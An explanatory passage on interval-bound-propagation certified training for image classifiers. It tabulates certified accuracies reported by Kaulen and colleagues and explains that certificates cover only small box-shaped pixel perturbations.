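Most recent comparisons of IBP-based training use small images, CNN7 or a similar network, and box-shaped perturbation regions. The last column gives the highest certified accuracy that Kaulen and colleagues tabulate from their own search, which used the test images for tuning:

| Dataset | Input values per image | ε | Certified accuracy |
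|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 94.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2/255 | 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 35.35% |
| TinyImageNet | 12,288 | 1/255 | 30.67% |

For a colour photograph with 256 brightness levels, ε = 2/255 lets each value change by up to two levels. MNIST allows a much larger change because its images are almost entirely black and white.

Certification can handle more than these common test cases. Researchers have used certified training on a reduced version of ImageNet, and randomised smoothing can certify predictions on full ImageNet photographs against changes measured by straight-line distance. Certifiers have also proved that small controllers are stable over much larger input regions.

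A certificate covers only the perturbations in its region. A box of half-width 2/255 around a photograph generally doesn't contain the same photograph after a slight rotation, or with a sticker on the object, because either can change some pixels by far more than two intensity levels. Kaulen and colleagues warn that their rankings may not hold for other kinds of perturbation.
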